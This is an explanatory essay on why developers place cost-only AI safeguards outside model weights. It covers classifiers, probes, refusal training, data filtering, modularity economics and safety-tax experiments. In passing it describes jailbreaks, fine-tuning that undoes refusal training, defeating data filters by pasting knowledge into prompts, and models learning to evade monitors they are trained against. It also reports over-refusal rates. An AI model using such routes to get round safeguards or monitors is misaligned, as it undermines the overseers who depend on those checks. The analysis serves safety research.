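# Why AI safety measures that bring only costs tend to sit outside the model's weights

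## Safeguards inside and outside the weights

AI developers seem to adopt a safety measure more readily when they can add it to a finished model and remove it later than when it changes the model itself. This tendency concerns measures that lower risk without making the model better at anything its users want. There are exceptions, since developers also train their models to refuse certain requests.

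A large language model's weights are a very large set of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a user's words. An in-weight safeguard changes what the model learns. An external safeguard runs around an unchanged model, so the developer can alter or remove it without retraining. A developer that hosts its model can choose freely between the two, because it keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (API). The publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, has much less choice.

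### The path of one request

Suppose a network engineer asks a hosted model how a certain kind of malware spreads, because she wants to keep it out of her company's systems. Her question is hard to classify. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on detecting cyber misuse, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) observe that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones.

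Two safeguards may have shaped the model's answer before the user types anything. One is data filtering. The developer may have used keyword lists or automated classifiers to remove documents on attack methods from the training data. Whatever the model fails to learn as a result is missing from its weights, and the developer can restore it only by training on the missing material. For a user, pasting the missing knowledge into the prompt is easier than retraining, and it can defeat the filter, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced models.

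The other early safeguard is refusal training. After its first round of training, a model has broad abilities but may not follow instructions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They show it examples of the answers they want, including refusals, and then reward the answers preferred by human raters or by AI systems working from written principles, all of which changes the weights. The Frontier Model Forum points to research in which further training (fine-tuning) reversed refusal training, sometimes with just dozens of harmful examples. Users can also bypass it without any training by wording a request in a way that the model fails to refuse, which is called a jailbreak.

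Despite that fragility, a developer can't simply switch refusal training off for some customers. To offer them a model without refusals, it must train, test and serve a second set of weights. If the safeguard is external, the developer can change a setting and keep serving the same weights.

When the engineer sends her question, the developer's servers typically check her account first. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by level of risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually past seven days, it loses access to the model. A rate limit caps the number of requests a customer can make in a given period. The servers then add a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before her question. In *Sysformer* (2025), a study of protecting models whose weights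 stay frozen, the system prompt instructs the model to answer "as helpfully as possible, while being safe".

An input classifier comes next. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, AI system that judges whether a request or response is harmful. It gives the text a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold the developer sets. A question that scores 0.6 is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 but allowed at 0.7, so changing one number changes what every customer can ask. The simplest classifier is an ordinary language model instructed to say whether a text is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, presents a more specialised kind. Anthropic's researchers wrote rules on allowed and disallowed content, which permit recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. They used the company's Claude model to generate many example prompts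 and answers under those rules, then trained the classifiers on the examples. When the rules change, Anthropic retrains the classifiers without changing Claude.

If the question passes, the model starts to compute an answer, and here a probe can act. A probe is the middle case between inside and outside: a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations without changing its weights. Activations are the long lists of intermediate numbers that a model produces as it works through a text, one list for each token (a word or piece of a word). In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe has a list of learned numbers of its own, w. It multiplies w into the activations x of each token at one middle layer and averages the results over the n tokens of the text:

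score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

Here b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. When the score exceeds the threshold, the developer can step in. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The Google DeepMind team also built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears texts that score below the lower threshold and flags texts that score above the upper one. Only the uncertain cases in between go to a full language model.

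None of this changes the weights. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers and made sure that training them did not affect the model. Still, a probe is more closely tied to a particular model than other external safeguards are. It reads the model's activations, which only someone running the model can see, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain their probes for each new version of a model.

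An output classifier then checks the answer and can cut it off partway. Anthropic's classifiers have been able to do this since the Claude 4 models, according to the company's *Handle streaming refusals*. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes the two tiers OpenAI uses against biological misuse of GPT-5's thinking models: a fast classifier identifies the topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. A developer can also use a fallback, which sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does on some topics with Claude Fable 5.

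### Five categories of mitigation

The Frontier Model Forum sorts what developers do into five categories, four of which fall fairly cleanly inside or outside the weights. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering data, "unlearning" specific knowledge after training, or distilling a narrower model from a broad one. Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keep to its intended goals. Both change the weights. Detection and intervention covers classifiers, probes, human review and the blocks that follow from them, while access control covers identity checks, tiered access, staged release and limits on what a model can do in its environment. Neither of these changes the weights. The fifth category, supporting ecosystem mitigations, helps other people, for instance by sharing information about threats or supporting better screening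 of DNA orders, so the claim does not apply to it.

The Forum does not name two of the safeguards on the engineer's path, system prompts and fallback, though fallback matches its description of an intervention.

| Safeguard | Forum category | Changes the weights? | What removal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Capability limitation | Yes | Training on the missing material |
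| Refusal training | Behavioural alignment | Yes | Fine-tuning, or a second model |
| Account checks | Access control | No | A change of permissions |
| Rate limit | Access control | No | A change to one number |
| System prompt | None | No | Deleting the text |
| Input or output classifier | Detection and intervention | No | Switching it off |
| Probe | Detection and intervention | No, but it reads activations | Switching it off |
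| Fallback | Detection and intervention | No | A change to a routing rule |

The distinction is not always clear. A classifier that screens live requests is external, but the same classifier affects the weights if a developer uses it to screen training documents. Access control can also determine who gets to use a model with different weights, as when a developer gives vetted safety researchers a version with less refusal training.

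### What counts as "cost-only"

A cost-only safeguard lowers risk without making the model better at anything its users want. This definition is hard to apply.

Training on human feedback is an in-weight safeguard that is hard to classify. As a whole it is not cost-only, because the process that produces refusals also teaches the model to follow instructions, and the same datasets contain both refusals and helpful answers. Only the refusal component mostly restricts the model, and even refusals can be useful to a company that wants its customer-facing chatbot to decline some requests. The claim that cost-only safeguards tend to sit outside the weights has to apply to each component separately. Otherwise a developer could fold any restriction into a useful training run, the restriction would no longer count as cost-only, and no in-weight safeguard could count against the claim. Judged by components,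 refusal training is a largely cost-only safeguard that developers do put in the weights. They may accept it easily because they were going to run post-training anyway.

Classifiers raise the opposite difficulty, because they add no capability but can permit a release that earns revenue. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its policy let it deploy more capable models as long as safeguards kept the risks acceptable, and that it hoped classifiers would meet this condition for models able to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, presented the fallback on biology and cybersecurity as a way to bring users the model's capability in all other areas sooner. Even users benefit from the classifier if the alternative is no release, but the definition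 counts it as a cost because it compares the model with the same model without the classifier. The definition also leaves out the developer's revenue. Revenue would not settle where a safeguard should sit anyway, because an in-weight measure that made a release acceptable would earn the same money.

Some external controls fail the definition for another reason. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the caps are meant to protect against abuse but also to give all customers fair access, which users want. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists "frontier_llm" among the categories of requests that Claude's classifiers can block. This category covers requests that could help someone develop competing AI models, a use that Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. Counting every external control would therefore overstate how many cost-only safeguards sit outside the weights.

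### Four explanations and their predictions

Developers say they add external measures because refusal training alone does not reliably withstand attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that models with extensive safety training remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, and Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind judge current training techniques not robust enough. This may not fully explain the choice, because the Google DeepMind team also concedes that its probing techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. Weak refusals could also lead a developer to change the weights more drastically, and four explanations address why it might prefer not to.

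External measures may be easier to tune. A developer can raise or lower a threshold after release, and Anthropic expected to adapt its classifiers' rules rapidly as new attacks appeared. If tunability drives the choice, developers should retune their external safeguards often between model releases, loosening them as well as tightening them. The documentation shows some signs of this. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company's systems are still being calibrated and may flag legitimate security work. Anthropic reserves the right to change which blocked requests it bills for as it measures false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. But developers can also patch refusal training, at the risk of making a model refuse too much. Tunability therefore explains the choice only if external safeguards are meaningfully faster or cheaper to fix, and long periods without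 threshold changes would be evidence against it.

Failures may also be easier to attribute when safeguards sit outside the weights. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the customer usually receives a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and Bricken and colleagues distinguish these blocks from refusals by the model itself. When the model refuses, there is no separate part that an engineer could inspect or replace. If this explanation is right, a developer should be able to find the faulty component and repair it without changing the model or the other safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the idea some support, since it recommends testing safeguards one at a time to locate their weaknesses. It also warns that components that work properly in isolation can fail in combination. Easier attribution explains little if most serious failures come from such combinations, or if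 repairs regularly include retraining the model.

Capability protection is the easiest explanation to measure. The training data that might help someone modify a dangerous pathogen also lets a model assist with vaccines, and the Forum expects that removing all such material would severely degrade the model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. If the explanation is correct, a model with an in-weight safeguard should do worse on tests of ordinary ability than the same model without it, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. The loss would have to extend beyond the dangerous subject, because few paying customers would miss a model's knowledge of nerve agents. External safeguards can also make a model less useful. If a classifier wrongly blocks the network engineer, she gets no answer, or a weaker one from a fallback model. But the model keeps the capability, and the developer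 can restore access for chosen people. OpenAI does this through trusted access, its programmes that give vetted users in the life sciences and cybersecurity a version with fewer restrictions.

Finally, external safeguards are enforceable only when the weights are private. A company that hosts its model can send every request through a classifier, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can leave the classifier out. Publishers of open-weight models can therefore be expected to put more effort into data filtering and refusal training, hold back their most dangerous models, or accept weaker protection. Private weights make external safeguards possible but don't give developers a reason to prefer them. Even so, the behaviour of open-weight publishers is evidence about the other explanations. If they readily build safeguards that bring only costs into their weights, the capability loss is probably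 bearable, and hosted developers probably use external safeguards for convenience. If they mostly go without, the capability loss may be deterring both groups, although a publisher might also leave a safeguard out because it expects users to remove it.

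## Theoretical reasons to prefer removable safeguards

Software engineers and economists have long studied when to keep one part of a system separate from the rest. By their reasoning, a safeguard outside the weights should be easier to revise and repair, but they also identify drawbacks to separation.

### Decisions that are likely to change

The classic argument comes from *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), which compared two ways of dividing a very small program into modules, meaning pieces of work that separate people could take responsibility for. The program read lines of text, rotated each line so that every word came first once, and printed all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design had a module for each step in the processing, such as reading the lines, rotating them or sorting the results, and these modules all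 worked directly on the same tables in memory. In Parnas's alternative, a single module stored the lines, and the others reached the text only through its functions, such as one that returned a given character of a given word.

Both designs worked, and Parnas pointed out that the finished programs might even be identical, but the alternative design was easier to change. The program packed its characters into memory in groups of four. Abandoning that format meant changing every module of the conventional design, but only the storage module of the alternative. Parnas concluded that designers should begin by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then build each module to hide one of them from the others, an approach he called information hiding.

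To guard against cyber misuse, a developer has to decide which requests count as harmful, how confident it must be before blocking one, which customers to exempt and what a customer gets after a block. An external safeguard keeps these decisions separate, in a classifier, a threshold, a list of permissions and a routing rule respectively. Refusal training puts the definition of harm and the required confidence into the same weights the model uses to write customers' code. Parnas's principle, that each decision likely to change should be isolated in its own module, therefore favours the external safeguard if the developer expects to revise these decisions.

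An external safeguard can still be hard to update if its functions are poorly divided. According to *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), fully retraining one all-purpose safety classifier for every new threat is prohibitively expensive, which is a reason to use several specialised ones. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that separates risk assessment from the policy on what to block, so its operator can change the policy without retraining the classifier.

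Separation also adds overhead when a system runs. Parnas warned that his design could be much less efficient than the conventional one, because the computer would keep switching between modules. Separate safeguards have a similar problem. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) contrasts safety training, which adds no computation when the model answers, with commercial guardrails, whose extra model calls add delay and engineering work. This contrast helps the paper's case for its own lighter guardrail, but it is hard to dispute that commercial guardrails add more overhead than safety training when the model answers.

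### Entanglement in the weights

If refusals occupied a separate part of the weights, a developer could revise them as easily as a classifier. Machine learning tends to prevent this separation. Drawing on experience at Google, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) argues that a trained system mixes its input signals so thoroughly that nobody can improve one part in isolation. If the typical values of one input change, the importance of all the others may change too. The paper calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applies it to learning settings and data selection as well as inputs.

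Examples of refusals are training data too, so the principle implies that adding them may change a model's answers to unrelated questions. It doesn't predict how much the answers would change, or whether they would get worse. Sculley and colleagues were also writing about prediction systems that predate today's language models by several years.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on five small open-weight language models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. They subtracted each model's weights before alignment or safety training from its weights afterwards, then extracted the main directions of that difference. If safety had a region of its own, these directions should matter for safe behaviour and for little else.

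In one experiment the researchers fine-tuned the models on maths problems mixed with harmful answers, which produced a change in the weights, Δ. They then replaced Δ with

Δ − PΔ

where PΔ is the part of the change that lies along the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell as they removed more, but so did the models' skill at maths, and it fell faster than when they removed random directions. In a separate experiment they kept only the part along the safety directions. Compared with random directions, this made training on maths more effective and training on harmful answers more effective too. The directions seemed to capture learning in general. The result rules out only a simple, linear kind of separation, in small models that had gone through ordinary training.

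A different training method might separate capabilities from the start. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added modules to a neural network before its main training and updated them selectively, so that each specialised in a subject such as virology or cybersecurity. Switching off a module when the model is in use removes that capability and leaves the rest largely intact. The resulting model approximates one that never saw the relevant data, and fine-tuning was less effective at restoring the knowledge than it was in models that had undergone unlearning after training.

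This safeguard changes what the weights learn, yet a developer could turn it on for one customer and off for another, which complicates any simple contrast between safeguards inside the weights and those outside. If the method works in large commercial models, the theoretical reasons to prefer removable safeguards will apply wherever the safeguards sit. But a developer would still have to choose the subjects before training, and that choice would be expensive to revise.

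External safeguards have dependencies of their own. Sculley and colleagues describe "correction cascades", in which engineers train a second model to correct the output of an existing one. The second model then depends on the first, and improving either can make the whole system worse. Probes clearly have this problem, and an output classifier has it to a lesser degree if its developer trained it on an older model's answers.

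Two safeguards can have correlated errors even if they never exchange data. Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10%. If the errors are independent, 1% get past both. If a new classifier misses only 8%, but half of its misses are requests that the model also fails to refuse, 4% get past both, even though the new classifier misses fewer requests than the old one.

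### The option to revise

Information hiding makes a design easier to revise. Economists have tried to value the ability to revise by borrowing the idea of an option from finance. An option is the right, without the obligation, to make a trade later, and it is worth more when the future is uncertain because its holder can decline a bad trade. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, list accommodating future uncertainty as one of three purposes of modular design, alongside managing complexity and letting people work in parallel. Modularity gives designers a similar option, because they can try a replacement for one module and keep the old version if the new one is worse.

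Suppose the quality of a new classifier, compared with the current one, follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so it is as likely to be worse as better. A developer that must adopt it gains nothing on average, while one that can keep the old version gains about 0.40σ. With two independent candidates, the expected gain rises to 0.68σ, and with ten it reaches 1.54σ. If each candidate costs the equivalent of 0.1σ to build and test, several are worth trying. If each costs 0.5σ, as might be the case if every trial meant retraining a large model, it isn't worth trying any.

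Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, identify three things that determine a module's net option value. One is σ, which they call its technical potential. Another is the cost of independent experiments, and the last is the module's visibility, meaning how far the designers of other modules have to take account of it. They approximate the value of a whole system as

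value ≈ NOV₁ + NOV₂ + … + NOVₙ − cost of creating the modular architecture

where NOV is the net option value of each module.

Safeguards against misuse probably have high technical potential, because developers can't foresee every attack. This also applies to safeguards inside the weights, so the case for external ones rests on the other two factors. A classifier is cheaper to experiment on than a large model. Changes to it are also less visible, because replacing a classifier needn't alter the answers to requests it allows, whereas a retrained model may answer every customer differently. However, the developer has to pay for the servers and software that let classifiers intercept requests. Once these are in place for one classifier, adding another should cost less.

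The size of these gains deserves little weight. Looking back on two decades of this theory in *Design rules*, Baldwin (2023) recalls a thought experiment about IBM's System/360 computers in which a modular system could be worth at least 25 times as much as a comparable integrated one. She concedes that practitioners could not use the method because nobody could tell them how to estimate σ. A traded share's volatility can be calculated from its past prices, but a design usually has no equivalent record. The theory can be used to identify which features make revision valuable, but not to estimate how valuable revision is for a particular safeguard.

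The option to change a safeguard is also worth little to a developer who never uses it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes external classifiers as attractive because they are easy to update. But *LiSA* (2026), a paper on safeguards that adapt during use, observes that guardrails for AI agents typically change little after deployment. Where failures are rare and users report them only occasionally, developers have few examples to train on, and repeated retraining is often impractical. Changing a threshold is much easier than retraining a classifier, so the two should be treated as separate options.

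### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 harmless requests a day, and answering each one is worth 1 unit. Its developer can protect it with a classifier or with a measure built into the model's weights. Both stop the same share of harmful requests, but the in-weight measure lowers the value of every answer by 0.5%.

The classifier blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, which costs 500 units a day. Its computing power costs another 0.001 units per request, or 1,000 units a day, bringing the total to 1,500. The in-weight measure costs 5,000 units a day. It would be cheaper than the classifier only if it reduced the value of answers by less than 0.15%.

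Now suppose that the developer sets a wide safety margin, deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The classifier blocks 5% of harmless requests, or 50,000 a day. A fallback model answers these instead and keeps 80% of their value, so each block loses 0.2 units, or 10,000 a day in all. Computing power brings the total to 11,000, more than twice the total for the in-weight measure. If the developer later cuts the blocks by 85%, to 7,500 a day, the classifier's total falls to 2,500, which is again lower than the in-weight measure's.

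| Invented case | Harmless requests blocked per day | Cost of blocks | Computing cost | Total cost | Break-even loss for an in-weight measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow classifier, no fallback | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.15% |
| Wide classifier with fallback | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 1.1% |
| Wide classifier after revision | 7,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 0.25% |

In general, the classifier is cheaper when

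d > b(1 − f) + c

where d is the share of value lost through the in-weight measure, b the share of harmless requests blocked, f the share of a blocked request's value that the fallback keeps, and c the computing cost per request. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the external safeguard wins. Running cost alone therefore can't settle the choice, but the power to revise can.

Revision helps more the sooner it comes. Suppose the developer starts with the wide classifier and needs t days to reduce the blocks. Over a year, the classifier costs 11,000t + 2,500(365 − t) units, against 1,825,000 for the in-weight measure, so the classifier costs less if the developer improves it within about 107 days. In-weight measures can also improve. If a new round of training cut the loss from 0.5% to 0.2%, the in-weight measure would cost 2,000 units a day, less than the revised classifier's 2,500. The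 safeguard that the developer can improve sooner and more cheaply has the advantage.

The example leaves out two complications. A developer could cut blocks by 85% by raising the classifier's threshold, but more harmful requests would get through, and the two safeguards would no longer offer equal protection. To save money without losing protection, the developer needs a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Requests also differ in value. A security company that keeps running into blocks may take all its business elsewhere, including the requests that the classifier would have allowed.

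A monitor stays informative only if the developer does not train the model against it, because such training can teach the model to escape detection instead of behaving better. This is a rival reason for keeping some safeguards outside the weights, unrelated to cost or revision.

### Two senses of blame

Separating a safeguard from the model makes it easier for engineers to find which component caused a failure. However, customers and regulators may then find it harder to tell which team or company is responsible.

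Separate safeguards make failures easier to trace. Parnas quotes a 1970 textbook that already credited modular design with this benefit, because engineers can trace errors to specific modules and so limit the search. If a harmful answer gets past a classifier, the developer can look up the answer's score. If the score was below the threshold, the classifier misjudged the text or the threshold was too high. If it was above the threshold, the software that should have stopped the answer failed. Engineers can also rerun the request with one safeguard switched off at a time. Refusal training allows no comparable search. Even with separate components, engineers may not find one that caused the failure if several errors happened to coincide.

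Finding the cause of a failure and deciding who answers for it are different problems, and solving one need not solve the other. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the ways accountability for AI breaks down, lists the inability to trace causes through a system separately from the dilution of responsibility among teams and organisations.

Modularity may make the dilution worse. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they often regarded questions about possible harms as outside their responsibility. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus trace this to the main attraction of modular design, which is that nobody needs to understand how every piece works. As a result, the knowledge needed to think about harm is scattered. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) restates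 the point that people take responsibility for the components they control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

A company might buy access to one firm's model and screen its answers with another firm's classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard. If a harmful answer reaches a user, the model's developer can blame the classifier, Meta can blame the threshold the company chose, and the company can blame both suppliers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which it is hard to trace where the failure occurred or who can fix it. Poor records are part of the cause, so the engineering advantage can also disappear when the components come from different companies.

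These works are about AI supply chains in general, so applying them to safeguards is an inference. The inference is weakest for a developer that runs its own classifiers around its own model, because outsiders can hold one company responsible for everything. Inside the company, the team that trains the model and the team that runs the classifiers may still blame each other for a failure. Easier attribution is therefore a good reason to prefer external safeguards only in the engineer's sense of locating the fault. A developer might also prefer them because they let it blame someone else for failures.

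### Easily removed, easily dropped

Parnas also observed that if a system's lower modules do not depend on its upper ones, a designer can remove the upper ones and still have a usable product. He counted this as a benefit, since the remaining modules could serve as the basis for something new. A model likewise works without the external classifier that protects it. In a commercial product this is also a weakness, because the company can remove the classifier and still have a model to sell.

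In the worked example, a developer that switched off the wide classifier would immediately save 11,000 units a day. A developer losing customers to a less restrictive competitor could do this in an afternoon and regard the change as temporary. Removing the in-weight measure would save less and take longer, which would give people inside the company time to object. On this argument, developers may prefer removable safeguards partly because they can abandon them when competition gets harder. The same flexibility makes these safeguards cheap to improve but unreliable as commitments.

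A developer can, however, make the removal of a safeguard visible. It can record who made each change to a threshold and why, and require approval from someone who isn't responsible for sales. It can also publish what it blocks and announce any changes. An outside auditor could read the records and regularly send the live service a fixed set of harmful test requests. If the service suddenly allowed more of them while the model stayed the same, the auditor would know to check the safeguards outside the model. In-weight safeguards are harder to audit. When a new model refuses less often than its predecessor, the developer may have weakened its refusal training, or the change may be a side effect of other training. In-weight safeguards aren't permanent either, since a developer can leave them out of its next model.

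Engineers don't always have the discipline needed to make the removal of a safeguard visible. Sculley and colleagues observed that researchers and engineers may treat a system's settings as an afterthought and may not think testing them is important, even though mistakes can cause serious problems. They also warn about optional branches of code that stay in a system after they are no longer needed, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. A safeguard that depends on a setting could similarly lapse by accident, without any commercial pressure.

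Audits can also miss selective removal. A developer might keep its classifier on for the public but switch it off for a few large customers. An auditor with an ordinary account would see only that account's settings, and would need access to the developer's configuration records to detect the exemptions.

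## Experiments on what changing the weights costs

Researchers have tested the capability-protection explanation by measuring how much ordinary ability a model loses when they train it to refuse requests or filter its training data. Crude refusal training can cause a very large loss, but careful training makes the loss much smaller. Filtering seems to cause little loss outside the filtered subject and closely related ones, at least in the small models that researchers can afford to train from scratch.

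*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of an "alignment tax", in 2021. The term meant that an aligned model may be weaker than the raw model it came from. Lin and colleagues later used it for abilities that a model forgets during training on human feedback. "Safety tax" is a newer name for much the same loss.

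### Refusal training after reasoning training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss in three open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Other groups had trained the three models (s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B) to reason, starting from Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary model with about 32 billion weights. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each one on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times.

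The researchers compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they built, a short, fixed passage of thinking leads to a refusal. SafeChain, from another research group, has long chains of reasoning before the answer. They tested safety by putting 1,000 harmful questions to each model and having a separate moderation model count the harmful answers. They tested ability with competition mathematics (AIME24), a broader set of maths problems (MATH500) and doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA). The results for s1.1-32B were as follows.

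| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

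Reasoning training had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal made it safer than it had been before that training, but also lowered its average accuracy on these tests by 30.9 points, to below its level before reasoning training. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, its score fell from twelve correct answers to four. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

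Huang and colleagues tested the accuracy of the other two models only on GPQA. Training on DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 29.5% to 1.2% for LIMO. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point but reduced its harmful answers only to 42.1%. LIMO lost eight points under SafeChain and became no safer, with harmful answers at 30.5%. The accuracy a developer gives up for a given gain in safety therefore varies, and a poorly matched dataset can lower accuracy without making the model safer.

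A laboratory that trains for safety and reasoning together probably sees a much smaller drop in reasoning than this. In the experiment, safety training is a separate last step with no reasoning problems, so nothing in it corrects a decline in the model's reasoning. A model that sees the same short thought before every refusal may also learn to think less about everything. Huang and colleagues describe their pipeline as simplified, and they quote DeepSeek's account of making R1, in which the final stage aimed at harmlessness and helpfulness while also refining the model's reasoning. A developer that trains for both at once can watch both scores and change the mixture of data. The 30.9-point drop is therefore better evidence of how much careless refusal training can harm reasoning than of how much reasoning a large developer's model loses.

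### Attempts to reduce the tax

Xie and colleagues suspect that much of the loss arises because the safety examples come from another source, usually a different AI model, and fine-tuning on them pulls the model towards an unfamiliar way of reasoning. In their method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), the model being trained first restates each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. Software replaces restatements that are too long or that comment on the task with the original text. Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual.

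The researchers tried this on s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, with three safety datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Safety dataset | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after DGR | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 9.1 points |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 13.7 points |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 15.5 points |

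DGR barely reduced safety, with average scores on three safety tests between 96% and 98.4%, against 38.3% for the untreated model. But a loss of 9 to 15 points in reasoning would be hard to accept in a commercial product. DGR recovered about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal and only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. The amount of data also seems to matter, since reasoning got worse as the researchers added more ordinary safety examples, though ten were enough to make the model refuse effectively.

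Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came closer to an integrated pipeline. They trained models on harmful prompts, reasoning problems and harmless prompts together, and rewarded good answers to each. At every step, the training software calculates a direction in which to move the weights for better safety, gₛ, and another for better reasoning, gᵣ. When the two conflict, SAVeR² replaces the safety direction with

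g̃ₛ = gₛ − [ min(0, gₛ·gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖² ] gᵣ

When the safety step would damage reasoning, the product gₛ·gᵣ is negative, and the formula removes the part of the step that points against reasoning. Otherwise the formula changes nothing. For a toy model with two weights, let gᵣ = (1, 0) and gₛ = (−1, 2). The product is −1, so the corrected direction is (0, 2). The corrected step still moves the second weight but no longer moves the first in the direction that harms reasoning. The correction fully removes the conflict only for very small steps, and Sun and colleagues derive a limit on the damage that larger steps can do.

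They applied the method to DeepSeek reasoning models of three sizes and averaged five tests of maths, coding and general knowledge.

| Model size (weights) | Ability before | Ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The loss of ability in these experiments is between zero and 1.3 points, although the figure for the largest model comes from a single test.

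Even the older methods appear to lower scores less here than in the work of Xie and colleagues. Safety training with STAR-1 lowered the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model's score by about 4 points, compared with 17 for s1.1-7B. The two groups used different models and tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a single published figure for the safety tax is a poor guide to how much another developer's model would lose.

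SAVeR² does increase false refusals. On harmless prompts chosen to look like harmful ones, the untreated DeepSeek model refused 4.7%. It refused 47.7% after safety training without harmless examples, and 22.3% after safety training that included them. Most customers rarely send such prompts, but the network engineer who asked about malware might send them all day. To reduce these refusals, a developer must train the model again, because there is no threshold to adjust. For the full DeepSeek-R1, one training run took 500 steps on 1,024 chips. Lost accuracy therefore looks like a weak reason for a well-resourced developer to avoid refusal training. The difficulty of correcting false refusals is a better reason, and it supports the argument from tunability.

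### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering gives the strongest evidence against the capability-protection explanation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on the full dataset, and others on a version without text related to biological threats.

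The filter has two stages. The researchers first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. Training documents with at least two of these terms go to the second stage, and the rest, more than 90%, are kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier processes the whole document and removes it if the document scores above a threshold. The classifier was trained on examples labelled by experts, so it can distinguish a general biology text that mentions pathogens from one that explains how to modify them. Because it processes so few documents, it used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

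The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document the keywords flag, about 8% in the main phase of training and 9% in the final one. The weak version uses the classifier in the final phase, which reduces the share removed there to 5%.

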